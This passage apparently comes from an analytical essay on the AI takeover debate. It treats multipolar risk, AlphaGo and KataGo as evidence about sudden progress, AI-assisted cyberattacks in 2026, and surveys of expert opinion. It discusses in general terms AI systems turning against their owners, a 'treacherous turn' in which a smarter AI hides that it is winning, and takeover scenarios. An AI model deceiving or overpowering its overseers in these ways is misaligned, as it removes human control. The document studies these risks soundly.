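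They could also share a fault, especially if openness leads developers to use the same code. Suppose a design has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that turns a system against its owner, and ten systems are in use:

| Designs | Chance that at least one system turns | Chance that at least six do |
|---|---|---|
| All ten share one design | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Ten independent designs | 40 percent | 0.0003 percent |

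Whether many AIs are safer than one depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence. Designing the systems independently makes it almost certain that most will stay loyal, but much more likely that at least one will not. This is good if the loyal systems can contain a rogue one, but very bad if a single rogue system can release a microbe that nobody can stop.

Even AIs without such a flaw could cause harm by reacting to one another. Bostrom's example was the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in the US stock market that involved very simple programs. He also doubted that a balance of power would last, because one AI or a coalition might make a breakthrough.

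In the most hopeful version he could construct, AIs compete for human customers and investors, much as companies do. But companies operate under laws that a state can enforce. He thought that without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to seek protection from whichever strong power seemed likely to win. This is the closest the paper comes to answering McCluskey, and it does not explain how a state could keep control of AIs more capable than its own officials.

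### Open models and cyberattacks in 2026

By 2026 powerful AI had spread widely, though OpenAI kept its own best models private. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best proprietary ones. Published algorithms are less useful to small groups because training is expensive, but downloading a finished model avoids that cost. A company cannot recall a downloaded model the way it can close the account of someone who misuses its service.

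With gaps this short, if a leading company took Bostrom's six-month pause and everyone else continued at the same pace, its rivals would pass it within weeks, and free models would catch up about halfway through the pause.

Cyberattacks offer an early test of whether defenders can keep up. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined hacking software designed for testing defences with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. Keeping a model private therefore doesn't fully prevent attackers from using it.

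The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. They were also easy to detect, though that may change, so they were very different from the microbe that would be impractical to stop.

Defenders have gained from AI too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Altman imagined good AIs acting together, but a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers look for the one organization that has not. David Chismon,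 one of the agency's technology chiefs, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody could yet rely on autonomous defences.

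## AlphaGo's victory as evidence about sudden progress

OpenAI's founders had worried mainly about DeepMind. Three months after they launched their company, a DeepMind program called AlphaGo gave Hanson and Yudkowsky a new subject of disagreement. AlphaGo played Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. From 5 to 9 October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result only in January 2016, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how the program worked. Between 9 and 15 March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Google (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate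 challenge*, called this a milestone that came "a decade earlier than many predicted".

Bostrom's argument depends on progress being fast and on one project pulling ahead. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was an example of both, while Hanson thought a program for a single board game was weak evidence about either. They disagreed partly about how much of AlphaGo was new.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which allows roughly 10^360 sequences of play. No computer can check them all, so DeepMind used two neural networks to narrow the search.

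The policy network identifies moves worth considering. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result. A copy of this network then played against older versions of itself and learned to favour moves that led to wins. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

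A tree search brings the two together. The program plays out thousands of possible continuations, and at each step follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Here Q is the move's average result, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is how often the search has tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good, but P is 0.4 for one and 0.15 for the other. The search tries the first move first. After two tries its bonus has fallen to 0.4/3, or about 0.13, so the search switches to the second, whose bonus is still 0.15. When a continuation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end, and updates Q for every move that led there. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

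Much of AlphaGo's technology was already familiar. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Go programs had benefited from AlphaGo's kind of tree search since 2006, and programmers had started to consider deep neural networks in late 2014. The main additions were a value network that could evaluate a whole board and a way to combine it with the other components. Even so, performance improved greatly. Without any search, DeepMind's policy network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, while an earlier network had won 11 percent. According to a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a program can share nearly all its technology with its predecessors and still break the trend in performance.

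### Yudkowsky's case and the fourth game

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, wrote after the second game against Lee that everything about AlphaGo fitted his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He wrote that "one company with a big insight jumped way ahead of everyone else", even though DeepMind had published its method. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used few of the refinements that made the best existing programs strong. Hanson had explained in 2008 that AI companies were not trading modules because AI was still so poor. Yudkowsky pointed out that the technology was much better by 2016 and DeepMind still hadn't needed to trade.

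He also thought AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability. He joked that AIs were about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". The change seems to have been slower, judging by DeepMind's own figures. Fan Hui, a professional of only the second rank, won two of five informal games against AlphaGo in October 2015, and a later version didn't beat top professionals 60–0 online until January 2017. Fifteen months is still very short compared with the decades programs had spent below professional level.

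Yudkowsky's post also touches on the treacherous turn. Commentators had thought the first games were close, or even that Lee was ahead, because AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning and ignored the margin. Yudkowsky thought this accidentally illustrated how people might not realize until the end that they were losing to a smarter opponent. He added that AlphaGo probably had no model of human minds and was not hiding anything.

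Then Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo played strange, losing moves. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that the result "at least partially invalidated" it. He had laughed at professionals who thought they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes, and some of the apparent mistakes were real. He described the program as "superhuman with bugs", and admitted that MIRI had not thought in much detail about AI like that. The loss did little to weaken his claim about one company jumping ahead, which was the part Hanson cared about.

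### A product or a nation

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that AlphaGo looked like an ordinary case of a company improving one of its products. A small team working in secret can often do this, and occasionally a single innovation adds a lot to the product's value. Nations grow much more steadily because their output combines the work of many teams. A big nation would also hurt itself badly if it closed its borders to outside ideas, whereas a company can keep a project to itself.

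He defined AGI as software with nearly human competence at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. He compared its scope to that of a nation, and a Go program's scope to that of a typical software product. He therefore expected many teams in many companies to build AGI, sharing a lot with each other, with none of them very far ahead.

Hanson said he would change his mind if believers in foom assembled a dataset of software projects and innovations and found a group of AI programs whose gains were unusually lumpy and unusually broad. One could use such data to estimate the chance that a small team would end up with most of the world's AGI. Yudkowsky did not produce such a dataset, but a reader of the post offered a little data on Arimaa, another board game at which a program had recently beaten the best human players. The program had gained about 400 points in a year on the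 Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning. Two changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were worth less. This is roughly the pattern Hanson expected.

His reply is convincing about Go, but he assumes part of what he needs to prove about AGI, because the fast learner that Open Philanthropy had in mind would be a single product with the scope of a nation. DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which learned dozens of games from screen pixels, was a very small example of such a learner, and Yudkowsky had cited it for that reason.

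### How far AlphaGo was above the trend

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had written that Go programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. (A dan is a step in the ranking of strong players.) That gives a rough way to size the jump. Crazy Stone, one of the best commercial programs, had an Elo rating of about 1,900, according to figures from DeepMind (2017). The later versions of AlphaGo are in a paper from the same year by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

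| Version | Result | Elo rating | Processors used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

One dan is worth about 230 Elo points among amateurs, so AlphaGo Fan was about five dan above Crazy Stone. That put it about five years ahead of Bostrom's trend of one dan a year. AlphaGo Lee was about eight years ahead.

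These estimates depend heavily on the starting point. By January 2016 there were newer results than Crazy Stone's. Facebook's program had improved by two or three dan in a few months, to a solid 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly using neural networks. Computer-go.info rates a top professional such as Lee as equal to a 9-dan amateur, which put Zen only two dan below him, or about two years of progress. The site also warns that its data mix different rating systems and very different machines, from two-core laptops in 2014 to the cluster of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs that AlphaGo used in 2015.

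Forecasts of superhuman Go also varied more than DeepMind's "at least a decade away" suggests. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. Progress then slowed, so he might well have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2014.

The research group AI Impacts measures discontinuities by how many years of earlier progress they equal. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* finds none above ten years between 1984 and 2018, and one notable jump of four years in 2008. The group's page on Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), instead measures the climb from beginner to superhuman level, which it puts at more than thirty years, ending in 2017. That figure is consistent with a sudden jump near the end but does not establish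 one. Yudkowsky's "week" covered only the very top of the human range.

More hardware explains some of the gain. AlphaGo on the large cluster, with 22 times as many GPUs, beat AlphaGo on a single eight-GPU machine 77 percent of the time. That corresponds to about 210 Elo points, or 47 points per doubling of GPUs. At that rate, DeepMind would have needed about 25 doublings to get from Crazy Stone's level to AlphaGo Fan's by adding processors alone. *performance trends in ai* (2017) similarly concludes from AlphaGo's results that exponential growth in hardware produced only linear growth in Elo, or less, and that anything better would need new algorithms. But the first few processors gave much larger gains than the last few hundred, and DeepMind also used a lot of computing power for training. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training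 runs was growing about tenfold a year in this period, partly because researchers had become willing to pay for it.

### Two forecasts that people confuse

There were separate forecasts for AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee. The big surprise was Fan Hui's defeat, although some later accounts describe Lee's as the one nobody expected.

The first is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, by Adrian (2015). It covered any professional, not Lee in particular. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast went from 30 percent before the match with Fan Hui to 90 percent afterwards. The rise actually came when DeepMind announced the match, since AlphaGo had won in October and the question didn't open until 22 December 2015. The 30 percent also looks less foolish because it applied to a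 single year. The same chance every year would give a probability of 83 percent within five years.

The second forecast was about AlphaGo's match against Lee. On 8 March, the day before the first game, forecasters on Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64 percent chance of winning, and those on Good Judgment Open, a similar site, gave it 65 percent. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February.

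Yudkowsky later remembered "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, giving AlphaGo only about a 20 percent chance against Lee. He had agreed with them and lost money on it. In a discussion on Good Judgment Open in February 2016, one superforecaster defended an estimate of 8 percent for AlphaGo, while others were above 60. Another participant on the site put the chance of a 5–0 win for Lee at 65 to 75 percent. Anyone could forecast on Good Judgment Open, so its averages don't show what superforecasters as a group believed, and Yudkowsky may be right about the people he was reading.

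After Lee Sedol lost the first two games, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* put the community's estimate of his chances at 25 percent, and he won the fourth game.

The hardest thing for outsiders to judge was how much AlphaGo had improved since October. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a discussion among Go players, Uberdude (2016) expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1 but was very unsure because of this. The ratings in the table imply that the March version would have beaten the October one in about 97 of 100 games. Everyone outside DeepMind was studying the games of a version that had since been replaced. Governments trying to follow a takeoff would have the same difficulty if companies told them only about models five months old.

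### The second round, over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, starting from random moves and the rules alone. A single network suggested moves and estimated the winner, and a tree search used those suggestions to find better moves. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who won, which made the next round of searching stronger. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

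Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as more evidence against Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind discarded all of it and got a better player. He argued that if accumulated knowledge and specialized parts generally prevented sudden gains, they had not done so here. He also wrote that reality "held a more extreme position than I did", because most of his 2008 argument had been about AI improving itself, and Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to leaving humans no hope of winning in about two years without self-improvement.

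Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool in a long series. Computers could already sort lists and make predictions by linear regression at a superhuman level, and nobody thought those tools had brought AGI close. Software that does many things has always needed complicated combinations of such tools, and he expected AGI to need them too. He conceded that neither view was easy to disprove, and said the best evidence would be the complexity of strong, broad systems once they were built. By that standard, the general-purpose language models of 2026 are evidence against his view, since one trained model can do a very wide range of work.

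AlphaGo Zero also provided some of the data on lumpiness that Hanson had wanted. Silver and colleagues compared designs and found that using a residual network, a newer type of network, added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Both gains are far larger than any in the Arimaa program. Researchers at Microsoft had published the residual network in 2015 as a way to recognize images. So the gains were lumpy, as Yudkowsky expected, but one of the two biggest came from another company's published work, as Hanson would have expected.

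AlphaGo Zero's three days of training also depended on a lot of hardware. In that time it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game takes 200 moves, it must have been playing about 1,500 games at once. Few organizations could afford that in 2017, but DeepMind's lead did not last. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo for anyone to download. The program used the same published method and had beaten professional players.

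AlphaGo's games against itself are also an unusually good source of experience. The rules of Go are completely known, a simulated game is a real game, and every game has a clear winner. In the terms of the earlier calculation about laboratory work, the share of research that cannot be sped up is zero. Yudkowsky expected that Hanson's side might now say the real world contains facts too hard for an AI to learn quickly. He asked them to write that assumption down, because the world would be in danger if it was false. The request is reasonable, and whether the assumption holds probably varies a lot between fields.

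### Few people had tried

Paul Christiano, who made his own case for a slow takeoff in 2018, later gave Yudkowsky a different explanation for AlphaGo. He said its makers could progress so fast because so little had been invested in Go before. The 2016 paper has twenty authors, while Facebook had only one or two people working on its program. If progress is proportional to effort, a team ten times as large improves by ten dan a year instead of one, so it can gain five dan in six months without any special insight. In an industry where thousands of people are already looking for every improvement, nobody can multiply the effort like that, and one company is less likely to find a large gain that the others have missed.

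Christiano's explanation is better than Hanson's because it explains why Go was unusual and predicts where else to expect jumps. *Issawiki* asks whether DeepMind's own failed attempts formed a smooth series or the company also saw a sudden jump internally, and the answer could test the explanation. Its weak point is the word "industry". Many people were working on neural networks in 2015, but hardly anyone was applying them to Go with a large budget. AI as a whole may be crowded and still contain a neglected area that turns out to matter for everything else. If it does, the many people working in other areas offer little protection against whoever gets there first.

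### Weaknesses that a person can exploit

Lee's one victory turned out to be less of a fluke than it seemed in 2017. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that plays far above human level. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played ordinary Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it. Its best tactic was to surround one of KataGo's groups of stones in a large circle, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the tactic and used it in early 2023 to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

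A machine can therefore be far better than any person on average and still lose to someone who knows its weaknesses. Yudkowsky had thought this close to impossible for a program clearly beyond human level. The result offers only limited comfort about a conflict with a hostile AI, because the researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from them. People facing a takeover might get only one attempt, against an AI that could have already looked for the same weaknesses and fixed them.

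### A fast climb in mathematics

AI has since improved almost as quickly at mathematics, a much broader skill than Go. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath set of difficult mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

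Percentages make a climb like this look more sudden than it is. If we treat each problem as an opponent and assume they are all equally hard, going from 5 to 97.6 percent is a gain of about 1,150 Elo points, or 82 a month for fourteen months. The true gain was probably larger, since the problems vary in difficulty. A model that improved steadily by 82 points a month would go from 25 to 75 percent in less than five months. AlphaGo gained about 1,700 points in the fifteen months between beating Fan Hui and its 60–0 run.

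FrontierMath is better evidence of sudden progress than Go for two reasons. The model that solved it was general-purpose, so Hanson's objection that a Go program is a narrow product does not apply. And by 2025 several of the richest companies in the world were competing to build such models, so the speed is hard to explain by neglect. The other half of Yudkowsky's prediction did not come true, because OpenAI's record in mathematics did not put it far ahead of Anthropic overall.

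Rapid progress in one field can show that human ability is not a natural stopping point and that outsiders may get only months of warning. It is weak evidence about whether one project can take over, since rivals may improve just as fast. Also, a computer can easily check success in Go and mathematics, and neither requires an AI to obtain equipment or overcome people who are trying to stop it. Better evidence would be one company's system improving this quickly at hacking, persuasion and running a supply chain while its competitors' systems did not.

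## The dispute over what AI experts believed

Nobody could check a forecast about superintelligence within weeks, as forecasters could with AlphaGo, so people on both sides of the takeover debate appealed to what AI researchers believed. They often merged four questions: when machines will match people, how fast superintelligence will follow, how bad the outcome might be, and whether anyone should work on the danger now. A researcher could, without contradiction, expect machines to match people in fifty years, superintelligence to follow slowly and the outcome probably not to be bad, and still think that work on the danger should start now.

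### Two lists of names

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam pointed out, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had all warned about AI, were not AI researchers. He quoted Oren Etzioni, Michael Littman, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, four researchers who did not expect machines to turn on people. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the popular fear was based on the false assumption that a smart computer would have a will of its own. Littman found it unrealistic to expect computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Ng said that most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to machine consciousness. Like Searle and Brooks, they were mostly responding to the fear that a machine would wake up, which Bostrom had not predicted.

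Scott Alexander responded the same month with his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He named ten living researchers, including Stuart Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He added Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had both expected machines to overtake people. To qualify, a researcher had to be eminent and to have made several strong statements about a near-term "singularity", an extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. These criteria combined predictions about timing with judgments about danger, so the roboticist Hans Moravec made the list for expecting machines to surpass people by 2050, although he welcomed the prospect.

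A list like Alexander's can refute the claim that no serious AI researcher is worried, which takes only one name, but it cannot show how common the worry is. In a field of 5,000 researchers, a diligent blogger could probably find ten eminent researchers who were worried even if only 1 percent of the field was. A list of eminent sceptics would have the same limitation.

Alexander's more useful point was that sceptics and believers wanted nearly the same thing. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought even a small chance justified some effort. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work, without panic or a ban on research. They still disagreed about how soon to prepare, which he thought depended mostly on whether takeoff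 could be too sudden for anyone to prepare later. He admitted he had seen less evidence than he would like that most researchers understood that possibility.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

To find out how common a view is, somebody has to ask a defined group of people and count the answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of this kind from 2012 and 2013, which Bostrom had already used in *Superintelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited about 550 people from four groups:

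| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10 percent | 60 percent | 35 percent |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15 percent | 90 percent | 36 percent |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5 percent | 55 percent | 19 percent |
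| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5 percent | 50 percent | 21 percent |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10 percent | 75 percent | 31 percent |

The figures for harm are averages, and the others are medians. Across all groups, the median date was 2022 for a 10 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The 2075 figure leaves out 28 people, one in six, who said the chance would never reach 90 percent.

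Overall, 31 percent of those surveyed replied, but 65 percent of the AGI conference participants did, so they supplied 42 percent of the replies. Many people at such conferences, like Goertzel, are trying to build general AI. Without the AGI group, the average estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome falls from 31 to about 27 percent. Among the Greek association and the most-cited authors, the two groups that mainly do technical work, it is about 20 percent.

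People who thought the subject was nonsense may also have ignored the invitation to Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who had not replied and got three answers. These didn't suggest that sceptics had stayed away, but they were far too few to rule it out.

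Who takes part in a survey can greatly affect its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 percent. The date and wording differed slightly, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

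The survey's answers about speed were awkward for Bostrom. He thought a takeoff lasting decades was improbable, but the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI. The survey also set an easier target than he did, since it required a machine to greatly surpass every individual human in most professions, not all of humanity combined. Alexander thought the practical disagreement depended on whether takeoff would be sudden, yet he quoted only the 75 percent estimate for superintelligence within thirty years and omitted the 10 percent estimate for two years.

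Müller and Bostrom's question about harm covered the overall long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, so an answer of "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment. The worst option, existential catastrophe, got an average of 18 percent overall and 8 percent from the most-cited authors, but an AI takeover is only one way such a catastrophe could happen. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie had polled 67 computer scientists more directly, asking about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few said "overwhelming".

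### Etzioni's table and its two headlines

Etzioni wanted to hear from more established researchers. In March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its Fellows a one-question survey on his behalf. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41 percent:

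| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0 percent |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5 percent |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5 percent |
| Never | 20 | 25 percent |

In September, *MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article about the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and 92.5 percent of the Fellows who responded said superintelligence would take longer than that or never arrive.

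But the same 54 people and the six who expected superintelligence sooner make up 75 percent who thought it would come. An editor with the opposite view could have used that number for an alarming headline. Both totals are correct, because "in more than 25 years" covers people who expect superintelligence in 2042 as well as those who expect it in the year 3000. Neither total shows whether the Fellows thought it would be dangerous.

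### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected mainly that Etzioni had claimed to report whether experts saw a threat but had not asked them about one. Russell was one of the Fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and he was surprised to be counted among people who saw no danger.

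Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close. He had written that the medians in his own survey understated the probability of late arrival. They argued that if a catastrophe more than 25 years away deserves no attention, neither does climate change. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because reactors might produce cheap electricity.

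These replies refute Etzioni's headline. Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But only 29 of the hundred had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. If it was 15, the share among all hundred could be anywhere from 15 to 86 percent, depending on what the other 71 thought.

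Müller and Bostrom's published tables cannot confirm the claim either, because they give only averages for harm. If ten of the 29 had said 60 percent and the other nineteen had said 1 percent, the average would still be the reported 21 percent, but only about a third of the group would have given an answer above 15 percent. However, Müller and Bostrom put the individual answers online, and Dafoe and Russell may have counted those.

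Etzioni's sample has the same weakness, since 113 of the 193 Fellows did not reply. The share of all the Fellows who expected superintelligence could be anywhere from 31 to 90 percent.

Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had summarized the same 29 replies in December 2014, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, and his summary is much less alarming. He reported that the most-cited researchers gave an "on balance good" outcome an average probability of 40 percent, the highest of any outcome, and existential catastrophe 8 percent. His version is fairer to the data than Dafoe and Russell's because it separates catastrophe from merely bad outcomes.

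Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He said that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and that his article had offered "unique data". He did not address the objection that his data were about dates.

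### Asking about speed and danger directly

In 2016 Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, working with Dafoe and two others, asked machine-learning researchers about all four questions. They invited everyone they could reach who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 people, about 21 percent, replied. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the results in detail.

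The researchers considered an intelligence explosion in three ways, each time assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point or that AI would do nearly all research:

- **Superintelligence:** The median chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession was 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within thirty.
- **Faster technology:** The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty.
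- **The feedback argument:** The median researcher saw about an even chance that AI doing research could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

So the experts took the idea seriously without expecting it to happen quickly. But the questions were about the whole world, and none covered whether one project would get far ahead of the others, so Hanson could have accepted all three medians and still rejected foom.

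The median researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Of the 74 people who described the public's most important misunderstanding about AI risk, 11 named the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Some researchers evidently thought the takeover argument was a mistake.

They were more supportive of safety work. Two thirds thought the problem Russell had described was at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while only 11 percent thought it had too high a priority.

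Starting safety work early is consistent with expecting advanced AI to be decades away. Muehlhauser had argued for an early start because he thought the necessary research and coordination would take decades. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher put a 10 percent chance on high-level machine intelligence within 15 years and a 50 percent chance within 40. Suppose making it safe takes 15 years of work. By those estimates, if people start at once, there is a 10 percent chance that it arrives before they finish. If they wait 25 years, the chance is 50 percent. They could start sooner if they saw it coming, but a sudden takeoff might give them no warning.

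AI Impacts also found that researchers were poor judges of what their colleagues believed. The researchers' forecasts varied greatly, yet more than half thought their views on timing differed "not much" from those of the typical AI researcher. An expert who tells a journalist what "nobody in the field" expects may therefore be sincere but wrong.

### How the question changes the date

The 2016 survey used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who were asked when this would have a 50 percent chance of happening gave a median answer of 40 years. But when AI Impacts asked other researchers how likely it was to happen within 40 years, the median answer was 30 percent.

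Another group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines could do every occupation. Their median estimate was 90 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation of jobs should come no later than full automation of tasks. The estimates differed even more for the next twenty years, with a median probability of 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations.

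In early 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, tested Müller and Bostrom's dates in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). He objected that only 29 of their 170 replies came from leading AI experts, while people from the AGI conference were the largest group. He also criticized Etzioni's question as ambiguous and its four answer options as too coarse. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition and surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website. The median date for an even chance was 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the roboticists and 2039 for the readers. Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 2040 was closest to the non-experts' answer.

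The AGI conference respondents explain only part of the difference, because the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey still gave 2050, eleven years earlier than Walsh's AI experts. Walsh also asked for dates only after people had judged whether machines would soon take over each of 70 occupations, and AI Impacts had found that thinking about jobs first can make forecasts decades later. But his non-experts answered the same questions in the same order and still gave early dates, so the order cannot explain why the experts were more cautious than the non-experts.

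### Surveys after 2016

Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in 2022 and 2023. They describe both rounds in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The dates are hard to compare across surveys because the definitions differ:

| Survey | Replies | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
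| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 (AI experts) | 200 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

The date experts forecast for human-level machines moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their views on how soon vastly superhuman machines would follow hardly changed. The median chance of this happening within two years stayed at 10 percent, and within thirty years it rose from 50 to 60 percent.

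The exact dates also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose one researcher is certain that the machines will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2100. Averaging their dates gives 2065, but averaging their probabilities gives a combined forecast that reaches 50 percent in 2030.

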